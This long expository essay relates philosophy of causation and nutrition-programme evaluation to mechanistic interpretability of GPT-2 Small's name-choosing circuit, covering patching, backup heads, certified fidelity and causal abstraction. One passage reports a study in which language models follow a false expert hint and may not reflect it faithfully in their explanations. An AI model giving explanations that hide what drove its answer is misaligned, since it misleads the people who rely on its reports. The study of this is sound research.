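- Almost 70 per cent of the children who qualified for extra food did not get it.
- The evaluators showed ten of the local workers some growth charts, and none of the ten recognised the one that showed a child growing normally.
- More than a third of the mothers whose children did get extra food said that nobody had ever discussed nutrition with them, either alone or in a group.
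- About a third of the women who received food for themselves shared it with someone else.
- Many mothers lacked the money or time to follow the advice.

The first three problems are failures to deliver the programme, while the last is another missing support factor. A mother who never heard the advice could not have followed it, even if she controlled every meal. In Tamil Nadu, workers had two months of training and close supervision, and children ate the extra food at the centre. So part of the difference in results may be that Bangladesh did not get the same programme. The published figures don't show how much of the shortfall comes from each cause. To test Cartwright's diagnosis, an evaluator would have to compare mothers who received the advice and controlled the food with mothers who received it but did not control the food.

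In 2003 the charity Save the Children complained that the World Bank had applied a "blueprint" from Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh with little effort to adapt it. The Bank's evaluators mostly agreed. A 1985 Bank study had described malnutrition in Bangladesh as essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment, and British aid officials had asked for more research before a large project began.

### Learning a cause from one case

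Each project affected many thousands of children, so evaluators had plenty of cases to compare. But a mother may want to know whether the project helped her own daughter, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could learn this from the daughter's case alone.

Hume, who defined causes by regularity, thought that we call one event the cause of another only after seeing many similar pairs. He allowed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that one careful experiment can be enough to identify a cause, but thought the experimenter then relies on long, more general experience that similar causes have similar effects.

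The American philosopher C. J. Ducasse rejected this in 1926. He held that the cause of a change is the only other change that took place in its immediate surroundings just before it. If pressing a switch is the only change in a room just before a lamp comes on, then pressing the switch caused the lamp to come on, and you can see this the first time it happens. But something else has nearly always changed too. A clock may have ticked just before the lamp came on, and to ignore the tick you must already know that clocks don't light lamps. This problem is much worse when a child gains weight over three months, because the harvest may have come in and a fever may have ended during that time.

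In 1971 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that we often see causation directly, because many ordinary verbs, such as "push", "carry" and "burn", describe it. Cartwright (2015), in *Single Case Causes*, gives the example of a cat lapping up milk. Anyone who sees this sees the cat making the milk disappear, and doesn't have to infer it from what other cats have done. The observer could be wrong, since the milk might be draining through a crack in the saucer, but people can be wrong about anything they see, so this is not a special objection to Anscombe. Her view is of limited use to an evaluator because nobody can watch advice making a child heavier, even though some relevant events, such as a grandmother giving a girl's egg to her brother, can be seen.

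### Five kinds of evidence about one child

Cartwright describes her approach as a middle way between watching the cause at work and running a trial on many people. In her example, she swallows a poison by mistake, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting), vomits violently and recovers. She lists the kinds of evidence that the emetic saved her. The table applies her list to an imaginary nine-month-old girl in Tamil Nadu, who gained 100 grams a month before the project fed her and 300 grams a month while she was being fed.

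| Kind of evidence | The emetic | The girl | General knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character of the effect | Her remaining symptoms fit the amount of poison still in her body | She starts to gain soon after the extra meals begin, by about as much as they could account for | How quickly extra food makes a baby heavier, and by how much |
| Side effects | There is a lot of poison in the vomit | The food is rich in iron, and her iron levels rise too | How babies absorb iron |
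| Support factors | She took the emetic before her body had absorbed much poison | She has no illness that would stop her from digesting the food | What food needs in order to add weight |
| Intermediate steps | She vomited | She eats the extra meals, and her family does not feed her less at home | That extra meals work by raising the total amount she eats |
| No other cause | She took no antidote, and few people survive this poison without help | No fever has just ended, and the family is no richer | What else makes babies gain weight |

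The last column shows that every kind of evidence relies on general knowledge from elsewhere. The facts about the girl come from her case, but an evaluator needs this general knowledge to tell which of them matter. Cartwright accepts this, and says that her approach is no use to someone who has no idea how the supposed cause might work. But the knowledge can be quite rough, and it need not come from earlier uses of the same treatment. A doctor who had never heard of the project could still judge whether extra meals had helped the girl. If the girl gains weight when and as much as the theory predicts, with the side effects it predicts, this is evidence both for the theory and for the claim that the food helped her.

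Some of this evidence would be conclusive if an evaluator could be sure of it. For example, if he has ruled out every other cause of the girl's weight gain, the food must have caused it. Evidence of intermediate steps is never conclusive on its own. The girl might have eaten more because she had recovered from a fever, or something might have prevented the extra food from adding any weight. Cartwright therefore suggests a sixth kind of evidence, that each step produced the next.

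Cartwright also thinks that finding all the support factors in place is conclusive evidence that the food caused the weight gain, but this depends on her definition of a cause. She counts the food as a cause if both it and the gain occurred and the food, together with conditions that actually held, was enough to produce the gain. If a good harvest was also enough to produce it, the food and the harvest both count as causes, which she accepts. But a finance minister deciding whether to pay for the food wants to know whether the gain depended on it, and the presence of every support factor does not establish this.

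Other causes are also hard to rule out, because babies who gain little weight for a month or two often recover without help. One study found that 37 per cent of a group of well-off American children would have qualified for extra food under the Tamil Nadu rules. A baby under one qualified if she gained less than 300 grams a month for two months, and could leave the programme after three months of feeding if she had gained 500 grams in that time. So a baby who always gained 200 grams a month would have qualified for the food and then left as a success, even if it had made no difference to her.

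### What a randomised trial shows

An evaluator who does not know what else makes children gain weight can run a randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets the treatment. Neither nutrition project chose its areas by chance. The planners in Bangladesh preferred places with basic health services and high vaccination rates, where children were already a little taller and heavier for their age than elsewhere.

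Cartwright explains the logic of a trial in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011). Suppose that the treated and untreated groups are alike in every other cause of the outcome, and that the outcome is more common in the treated group. If such a difference must have a causal explanation, the treatment must have caused the outcome in at least some of the people who received it. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups are alike, even in causes nobody has thought of, but does not guarantee it in any one trial, especially a small one. The groups may also later diverge if people know which group they are in.

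Cartwright (2022), in *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, also sets this out as an equation, based on work by the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland. For each child i,

O(i) = α(i)T(i) + W(i)

O(i) is the outcome, such as the child's weight gain. T(i) is 1 if the child gets the treatment and 0 if not. W(i) is the contribution of causes that work independently of the treatment, such as recovery from a fever. The remaining term, α(i), is the difference that the treatment makes to this child, and it depends on her support factors. If the two groups are alike on average, then

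average with treatment − average without treatment = (average α + average W) − average W = average α

The trial therefore measures the average of α across the children in it, but not how α varies from child to child. Suppose 70 per cent of treated children reach a healthy weight, and 20 per cent of untreated children do. At least two very different populations fit these figures.

| | Nobody harmed | Some harmed |
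|---|---|---|
| Healthy weight with or without treatment | 20% | 10% |
| Healthy weight only with treatment (helped) | 50% | 60% |
| Healthy weight only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 10% |
| Healthy weight in neither case | 30% | 20% |
| **Success rate with treatment** | 70% | 70% |
| **Success rate without treatment** | 20% | 20% |

The programme could harm a child if her parents think that the centre is feeding her and cut her meals at home by more than the centre provides. This happens to one child in ten in the second population, but a larger trial could not reveal it because it would give the same two success rates. The share of children harmed could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, with the share helped always 50 percentage points higher.

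An evaluator might detect the harm by dividing the children into groups. If, for instance, treated children in large families did worse than untreated children in large families, he would know the treatment had harmed some of them. But if he did not know what the harmed children had in common, he might never find the right groups.

Cartwright calls a trial's evidence about individuals "anonymous", because it shows that the treatment helped some of them but not which ones. The evaluator can still say that, for a randomly chosen treated child who reached a healthy weight, there is at least a 71 per cent chance that the treatment made the difference. In the first population, it helped 50 of every 70 such children, or 71 per cent. In the second, it helped 60 of every 70, or 86 per cent, and if the share harmed were at its maximum of 20 per cent, it would have helped all of them. To say more about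 a particular child, the evaluator needs the kinds of evidence in the previous table. If he learns that she had a fever that ended in the week the feeding began, for example, he should no longer treat her as a random pick.

### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

Even a perfect trial shows only that a treatment worked for some people in that trial. Cartwright contrasts this claim, "it works somewhere", with the one a government needs, "it will work for us". The average effect depends on support factors, so it will be the same in a new population only if the average of α is the same there, and the trial contains no information about that.

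Cartwright thinks governments will struggle to follow the common advice to rely on trials from places similar to their own. They would have to know which similarities matter, and researchers often run trials because they don't know this. She also doubts that a large trial is always the best guide. In an example from the economist Angus Deaton, a school, St Mary's, is considering a training programme that raised test scores in an excellent trial elsewhere. St Joseph's, down the road, has tried the programme and had a different result. If the two schools share most of the conditions the programme depends on, a careful study of St Joseph's alone may be more useful to St Mary's than the trial's average result.

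Similarity matters less when a treatment works nearly everywhere. The Heimlich manoeuvre, a sharp squeeze below the ribs that clears a blocked airway, relies on anatomy that almost everyone has. This is an example of what Woodward calls stability. But a few trials alone could not have shown that the manoeuvre works widely. People know this because they understand how it works.

### Reweighting the effect

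Pearl and another computer scientist, Elias Bareinboim, have worked out when a result from one population can be used to calculate the effect in another, and how to do it. In Cartwright's chapter, a footnote calls their account "wonderful". In the simplest case, researchers divide the people in a trial into groups, measure the effect in each group, and then average these effects using the target population's shares instead of the trial's:

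effect in the target = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target)

In Pearl's notation, with an asterisk for the target population, this comes from

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the group. The formula gives the chance of the outcome under treatment, and subtracting the corresponding chance without treatment gives the effect.

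Suppose that advice raises the share of children with a healthy diet by 20 percentage points in families where the mother controls the food, and makes no difference in other families. Suppose also that mothers control the food in 90 per cent of families in the place where the programme worked, but in 20 per cent in the place where it failed. These figures are invented, but they match Cartwright's diagnosis.

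- First place: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 points
- Second place: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4 points

A planner who applied the average effect from the first place's trial to the second place would expect 18 points and get 4. She could have used the formula to predict 4 without another experiment, as long as she knew that mothers in the second place controlled the food in only 20 per cent of families.

The prediction may not be very precise. If the trial had 1,000 families, only about 100 would have a mother who did not control the food, with 50 in the treated group and 50 in the untreated group. If about half of the children in these families had a healthy diet, the margin of error for the effect among them would be roughly 20 points either way. Such families make up 80 per cent of the second place, so the margin for the prediction there would be about 16 points, and the planner could not rule out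 an effect of 18 points. A trial intended to help the second place should have included far more of these families.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation is correct if four assumptions hold.

1. *The trial is sound.* It must measure the effect in each group without bias.
2. *The trial includes every group in the target.* If mothers controlled the food in every family in the trial, it would provide no estimate for families where they did not. An engineer has the same problem when she applies findings about a neural network to a kind of prompt she has never tested.
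3. *The groups are defined by facts from before the treatment.* If the advice itself persuaded some grandmothers to let mothers decide, a survey taken afterwards would give the wrong shares for this formula.
4. *The effect within each group is the same in both places.* Advice must bring the same 20 points in Bangladesh as in Tamil Nadu when the mother controls the food.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to justify. It would be false if the workers in one place could not read growth charts, or if mothers there controlled the food but could not afford to buy more. The programme itself can also make it false, as in a case that Cartwright deliberately simplifies. A good trial in Tennessee had shown that children learn more in smaller classes. When California reduced its class sizes in 1996, schools across the state needed extra teachers and classrooms at once, and there were not enough good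 ones. Learning did not improve across the state, and in some places it got worse. Researchers could have reweighted the Tennessee results by any mix of pupils, but they would still have been assuming that California's small classes would have teachers as good as Tennessee's.

Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to make such assumptions explicit by drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking each variable that may work differently in the two populations. A mechanical procedure then determines whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the target. Sometimes it produces the simple formula above, sometimes a more complicated one, and sometimes a proof that no formula will work without further data. A wrong diagram can give a wrong answer. A researcher who leaves a variable unmarked is claiming that it works the same way in both places, and she needs evidence about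 both to support the claim.

The formula can therefore replace a new experiment, but it still needs some information about the target. Before the project in Bangladesh began, the planners could have surveyed families there to find out who decided what small children ate. The survey would probably have cost very little compared with the project's 67 million dollars. But they would have had to think of the question without help from the formula. Suppose they had divided families by income instead, and that in the trial 90 per cent of mothers controlled the food in both rich and poor families. The effect would have been 18 points in both groups, so the formula would have predicted 18 points for Bangladesh, however many of its families were poor.

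## A circuit in GPT-2 Small, and what tests inside a model can certify

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can rerun it on the same input with one internal value changed, whereas nobody can rerun the Bangladesh project with different advice. All of the network's calculations can be inspected, and the same input always produces the same scores. In Pearl's terms, the network is a structural causal model whose equations are all known. It is hard, though, to tell which of its many thousands of internal values are responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for one small behaviour of one small language model.

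### Choosing between two names

OpenAI released GPT-2 Small in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is tiny by current standards. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how the model does this. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects.

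The model gives every possible next word a score, or *logit*, and a higher logit means a more probable word. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

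GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 *attention heads* each. An attention head copies information from one word's position to a later one and adds it to a running total that later layers read. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researchers, produces a given behaviour. The circuit for this task has 26 of the 144 heads, and its main parts work in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
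2. Other heads use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads* copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Most of the other heads in the circuit help with these steps or act as substitutes. Two others make the right answer less likely, and the researchers guessed that this keeps the model from being very confident when it is wrong.

### Activation patching

The main tool for finding such a circuit is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another run. An experimenter needs two prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one that lacks the information the task requires. Here the corrupted prompt could be the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". She then takes four steps:

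1. Run the clean prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and note the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the outputs of the heads under test with those from step 1.
4. See how far the logit difference has moved back towards its clean value.

If g is the logit difference, the recovery score is

recovery = (g patched − g corrupted) / (g clean − g corrupted)

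Suppose g is 3.5 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2.9 after patching. The recovery is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8, so patching these heads restores 80 per cent of the lost preference for "Mary".

Experimenters also patch in the other direction, putting a value from the altered prompt into the original run to see how much the output worsens. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that researchers who do this assume Lewis's counterfactual account of causation, often without considering its known problems. Patching also fits Woodward's definition of an intervention unusually well, because the experimenter sets the head's output directly, overriding its usual causes, and the change can affect the final answer only through that output.

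Two refinements helped Wang and colleagues find the circuit. The first, *path patching*, changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct one to the final logits. Ordinary patching mixes the head's own effect with those of later heads, which respond to the change. Path patching picked out three name movers. The second refinement was to remove a head, or "knock it out", by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Setting the output to zero instead can disrupt later parts of the model that rely on its usual average. The replacement keeps whatever is common to such sentences and deletes what is specific to Mary and John.

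### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, though they had expected the model to fail. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing the right name to the output. They chose the eight with the largest effect and called them *backup name mover heads*. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the knockout, while the other four had been doing something else, such as copying both names equally.

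This has the structure of preemption. The name movers produce the answer, but the answer hardly depends on them, just as the bottle's breaking did not depend on Suzy's throw. An experimenter who knocked out the name movers and looked only at the output would conclude that they do almost nothing. Mueller warns that interpretability research, the study of how networks produce their outputs, will systematically miss such causes because its methods test for dependence.

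The remedy for the geneticist with two groups of genes was to keep the second group inactive while varying the first. Wang and colleagues turned a similar idea into a general test, *completeness*. For every subset of heads in a proposed circuit, removing that subset from both the circuit and the model should leave the two performing about equally well. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the right answer. A researcher who has found only one of them will see it match the whole model on every prompt. But if she removes that circuit from the model, the model still gives the right answer through the second one, while her proposed circuit has no heads left to produce it.

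The 26-head circuit did well on easier tests. When the researchers knocked out everything else, it kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. It also passed the completeness test for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a search that picked heads one at a time to maximize the mismatch found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference of 3.56. Other parts of the model can evidently produce much of the logit difference when those heads are missing. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all.

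Compensation also occurs elsewhere. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knock out one attention layer of a model that is recalling a fact, another layer increases its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports compensation in models of several families and sizes, on text like that used in training. It was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the effect that was lost.

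The word "backup" suggests a head that waits until something goes wrong, like the second assassin. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of these components do not wait. In the intact model they already push against the main signal, in proportion to its strength, so when someone removes the signal the opposition goes too. To show this, they changed the main signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They call the size of the change a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from a prompt with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. If E is the contribution of another component to the right answer, their claim is that

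E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are fixed numbers for that component. If own is 1 and γ is −3, for example, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is neutral and 4 when it is reversed. An experimenter who saw only the first two figures might think that the component had switched itself on.

Ahmad and colleagues worked mainly with four larger models that had to judge whether statements were true. They fitted each line to three doses, and it predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that they could test followed the equation, and all seven pushed against the signal. If this is right, most of the heads that take over were never idle, and the case is less like the two assassins than it first seemed. The name movers are still just as much a cause of the answer. The finding also supports Lewis's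 advice to wiggle a part instead of removing it, since the results of a single deletion fit both explanations. Like Hooke's law, the equation holds only over a limited range, because the response levels off when λ goes far below −1.

### A claim as an average

Suppose an experimenter restores a set of heads on a few hundred pairs of prompts and finds an average recovery of 0.97. Papers often report such a figure without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to turn it into a certificate, starting with a statement of what the figure is an average *of*. The experimenter declares

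- an input distribution D, which determines how she draws the prompts;
- an intervention distribution Π, which determines how she draws the changes to the network;
- a score Y between 0 and 1, such as the recovery score with negative values counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

The claim is then about one number, θ, the average of Y over all the prompts and interventions that D and Π can produce, each weighted by its probability. The experimenter estimates it from a random sample of n tests. By an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, with probability at least 1 − δ,

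|sample average − θ| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

To get a margin of ε she therefore needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

For a margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. Since ln 40 is about 3.689, she needs 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, or 738 tests. A margin of 0.01 would take 18,445 tests.

The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible prompts. With 738 tests she can certify an average over trillions of sentences, and she needs no sentences from outside the declared distribution. The person with the spring had to rely on her knowledge of steel to say anything about weights she had not tried. Here, random sampling supports conclusions about untried prompts, but only about the average. A circuit with a certified average recovery of 0.90 could still fail completely on one prompt in ten, much as the nutrition programme could have harmed some children despite its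 average effect.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image-recognition networks and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network at every point in a continuous region of inputs. Because the proof rules out any disagreement within that region, the certificate needs no probability of error. The same guarantee for the name task would require a proof that covers its sentences, if someone could carry one out.

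### Looking at the results early

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the experimenter decides on the number of tests before she starts. In practice, people often watch the results come in and stop when they like them. Suppose she runs five separate batches, each with a 5 per cent chance of giving a wrong interval. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, and if she reports the batch she likes best, she may well pick a wrong one. If she instead checks a single growing sample repeatedly, the risk rises more slowly because the checks share data.

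Asiaee's solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95 per cent chance that *all* of them contain θ. She can then look at the results as often as she likes and stop whenever she likes. The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5 per cent chance of error, δ, among all the possible stopping points, giving 6δ/(π²n²) to the nth test. These shares add up to δ even if the testing never ends. Dividing δ this way makes the intervals wider. After 738 tests the margin is about 0.11 instead of 0.05, and she needs about 4,200 tests to bring it down to 0.05.

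Another kind of confidence sequence is much cheaper when the scores vary little. Imagine a gambler who doubts that the true average is as low as 0.90. He starts with one pound, and each test multiplies his money by

1 + λ(Y − 0.90)

where λ is now the size of his bet, which he chooses before seeing the result. If the average really is 0.90, the game is fair, and his chance of *ever* turning one pound into 20 is at most one in 20. So if he does reach 20 pounds, the experimenter can rule out an average of 0.90 with 95 per cent confidence, however often she has checked his winnings. If every test scored 0.972 and he always bet 0.5, the most that Asiaee allows, his money would grow by 3.6 per cent per test and pass 20 pounds after 85 tests.

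Asiaee tried both methods on the name task, restoring sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small. The table gives how many tests the betting method needed.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify at least 0.90 | Tests to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The method based on Hoeffding's bound needed 1,875 tests to certify 0.90 for the 13 heads and could not certify 0.95 within the limit of 2,000 tests.

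Copying the outputs of three heads from the clean run recovers nearly as much as copying those of all 13, but this does not mean that the other ten do nothing. The three are name movers, and their outputs already depend on earlier computation, including the output of the heads that detected the second "John".

These certificates apply to sets of heads chosen in advance. An experimenter who scans all 144 heads and reports the best one has 144 chances of a lucky result. The simplest correction is to divide δ by 144. With a fixed number of tests and a margin of 0.05, she would need 1,732 tests per head instead of 738.

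### Swapping a tenth of the units, or half

The certificate depends on the interventions as well as the prompts. Asiaee shows how much the interventions matter, using a network that correctly classifies more than 98 per cent of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units each. Asiaee shrank the second layer to 256 units in several ways and tested whether each smaller network was a faithful *abstraction* of the original. A faithful abstraction had to match the original both on ordinary images and after the same internal change to both networks.

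Each test used two images, say a 3 and an 8. Asiaee selected each of the 256 units with probability p. While both networks processed the 3, Asiaee replaced the selected units' values with their values for the 8, making the same replacements in both networks. The test succeeded if the two networks then output the same digit, and fidelity is the share of tests that succeeded.

| How the layer was reduced to 256 units | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
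|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units whose values vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At p = 0.1, the betting method certified the first abstraction at 0.90 or better after only 64 tests, but at p = 0.5 none of the three came near that level. The two columns used the same networks and images and differed only in the intervention distribution.

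The experimenter could not have calculated the second column by reweighting the first, as Pearl and Bareinboim's formula does for populations, because that formula requires the trial to include every group in the target. With p = 0.1, a typical test changes about 26 of the 256 units, and hardly any test changes more than 40. With p = 0.5, a typical test changes about 128, and hardly any changes fewer than 104. The first set of tests would therefore include practically none of the cases in the second.

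The abstraction's measured fidelity depends on the size of the interventions, so only someone who plans slight ones has reason to quote 0.990. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both mild and severe interventions. The score can also depend on how outputs are compared. At p = 0.5, a score based on the full set of probabilities was about 0.10 lower than one based only on the chosen digit, although the two roughly agreed under mild interventions.

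An experimenter may also want to concentrate on the interventions that seem most likely to cause failures. Asiaee allows this if the experimenter weights each result by the intervention's probability under Π divided by the probability with which she chose it. This weighting prevents her choice of interventions from making the average look worse than it is. But concentrating on likely failures does not always reduce the number of tests. One such strategy took 131 tests to certify the first abstraction at p = 0.1, about twice as many as random sampling.

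The choice of prompts can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 Small finds the right name by detecting which one occurs twice, repeating both names could cause errors. They tested this by adding a sentence to each passage. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and the model must name the person to whom John then gives some milk. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original passages. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

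A certificate for the original templates would not have revealed this, however many tests supported it. The description of the circuit did help show where to look, which is a good reason to want such a description. But Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these passages without it, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do when both names occur twice.

### Enough, but perhaps not necessary or unique

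Restoring the 13 heads is enough to bring back the right answer on most of the corrupted prompts. Researchers often describe such a result as finding *the* mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that this description adds two claims the test does not support. One is that the heads are necessary, so the model would have failed without them. The other is that no other set of heads would be enough.

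For example, the three name movers are enough to recover nearly all of the model's preference for the right name, but because of the backup heads, the model does almost as well without them. Joshi and colleagues endorse earlier advice to test in both directions, by restoring components in a corrupted run and by disrupting them in a clean one. Doing both would have revealed the problem here. But even if a set of heads passed both tests, other sets might pass them too.

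The name task is still a standard benchmark for circuit-finding methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants submitted circuits of several sizes and the judges measured how far these departed from the full model. On GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75, where 0 is perfect, and three entries that used quite different methods scored 0.02. If the three entries' circuits differ, the score is no reason to call any one of them the circuit that the model uses.

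Joshi and colleagues rank causal claims on Pearl's "ladder". The lowest rung is for claims about which things occur together, and the middle rung is for claims about what an intervention does on average. The highest rung is for claims about what *would* have happened in a particular case, which they regard as the hardest to verify. In one respect, such claims are unusually easy to test in a neural network, because an experimenter can rerun the same case with one change, which a doctor can't do with a patient. To find out what GPT-2 Small would have answered on a particular prompt if a certain head's output had been zero, the experimenter sets that output to zero and runs the prompt again.

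She cannot determine what the model would have answered "without the head", because that phrase does not specify a replacement. She could replace the head's output with zero, with its average output, or with its output on another prompt, and the model may answer differently in each case. Her claim about the single case can be certain as long as she states which replacement she used.

### States the network never reaches

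Any of these replacements may put the network into a state that no prompt would ever produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometrical reason in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that two internal values, plotted as a point, always fall on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. An experimenter who takes the first value from a run at (1, 0) and the second from a run at (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Each value is normal, but the network never produces them together. With enough patches, the same thing happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

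Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods of intervention in real models, and all three produced internal states measurably different from the natural ones. They stress that this alone does not make the methods invalid. If moving the state in that direction does not affect later layers, the difference does not undermine claims about the output. It does undermine them when it activates a pathway the network does not normally use. The output may then change as the experimenter predicted, but for a reason unrelated to her hypothesis.

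*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, from work by Aleksandar Makelov and others. An experimenter patches a combination of two activity patterns. One varies with the concept she is studying but has no connection to the output. The other could affect the output but is normally inactive. The patch uses the first pattern to set the second, and the model's answer changes through a route it had not been using.

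A certificate would not reveal this. The average effect of the patch might really be 0.97, and more tests would only confirm it. The figure would be a true causal claim about the network under that intervention, much as it is true that 40 newtons stretch the spring by 27 centimetres, but it would not explain how the network normally gets its answer. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues suggest penalising unnatural states when searching for the patterns to patch. In a model with seven billion parameters, this brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate, though they present it as a first step.

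Another safeguard is a control that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a false hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. He then tested whether the models used their internal record of the hint when they explained their answers. In one model, he found a pattern of activity that tracked the hint very closely, and altering it strongly affected the next word of the explanation. Altering a random pattern of similar shape had less effect, which seemed to confirm the finding.

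But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a pattern in the same way to scrambled labels, so it carried no information about which option the hint had named. Altering this pattern had 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect, so most of the hint's apparent influence was unrelated to it. He concludes only that the causal claim is "not established", and the model may still use the hint in a way he did not test.

### How researchers word their findings

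Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models to see how often the claims went beyond what the methods supported. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once for the method and once for the wording. For instance, they put patching experiments on the middle rung, but put statements that a head "encodes" a name, or that researchers had found "the circuit", on the top rung. By this measure, 53.5 per cent of the claims were worded in a way that could suggest stronger evidence than the method provided. Papers on finding circuits had the highest rate, at 64 per cent on average.

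Joshi and colleagues call the audit a pilot study and say it is not evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that the information can be read from the activity, and "the circuit" may just mean the one they found. When claims that rested only on such conventions were counted as acceptable, the rate fell to 47.0 per cent. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

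Language models did most of the coding. One made the first set of judgements, and seven models, including that one, then coded every claim independently. The models agreed only modestly on how strong the wording was, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They may also share biases because they trained on much of the same literature. People checked 43 of the 186 claims against the papers and corrected about one in six of those, mostly for details such as where in the paper the claim appeared. The sample of papers was also not random. It is reasonable to conclude that strong wording is common in this field, but not that exactly half of its claims go too far.

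On the pragmatic view that Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others, none of this would matter much, because interpretability should aim at measurable progress on well-chosen practical tasks. If a method lets people detect or correct some behaviour, they need not prove that it has found the one true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. They cite classifiers trained on a model's internal features, which did well on familiar data and failed when the data changed.

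The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An engineer who will use a method only on prompts like those in her tests can rely on its measured success, and can use a certificate like Asiaee's to judge how far to trust that measurement. She does not need to know whether another set of heads would have done as well. But if she wants to use the method on other kinds of prompts, two explanations that fit all her tests equally well may predict different results, and more of the same tests will not help her choose between them.

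## Two inputs that always matched in testing, and what tests leave undecided

A wrong explanation of a network can pass every test, even tests that alter the network's internal values. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a very small model whose two inputs were equal in every test. The post challenges causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm.

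### What an abstraction has to match

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that someone claims matches a more detailed one. The claim includes a mapping, which pairs each variable in the simple model with some part of the detailed one, and each intervention on the simple model with a change to the detailed one. In the version that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed for neural networks, the two models must agree after every permitted intervention. If τ translates the values of the detailed model into those of the simple one, the requirement is

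τ(detailed model after the change) = simple model after the matching intervention

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists give to small children and animals. The child sees two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. An obvious algorithm is to compare the items within each pair and then compare the two results.

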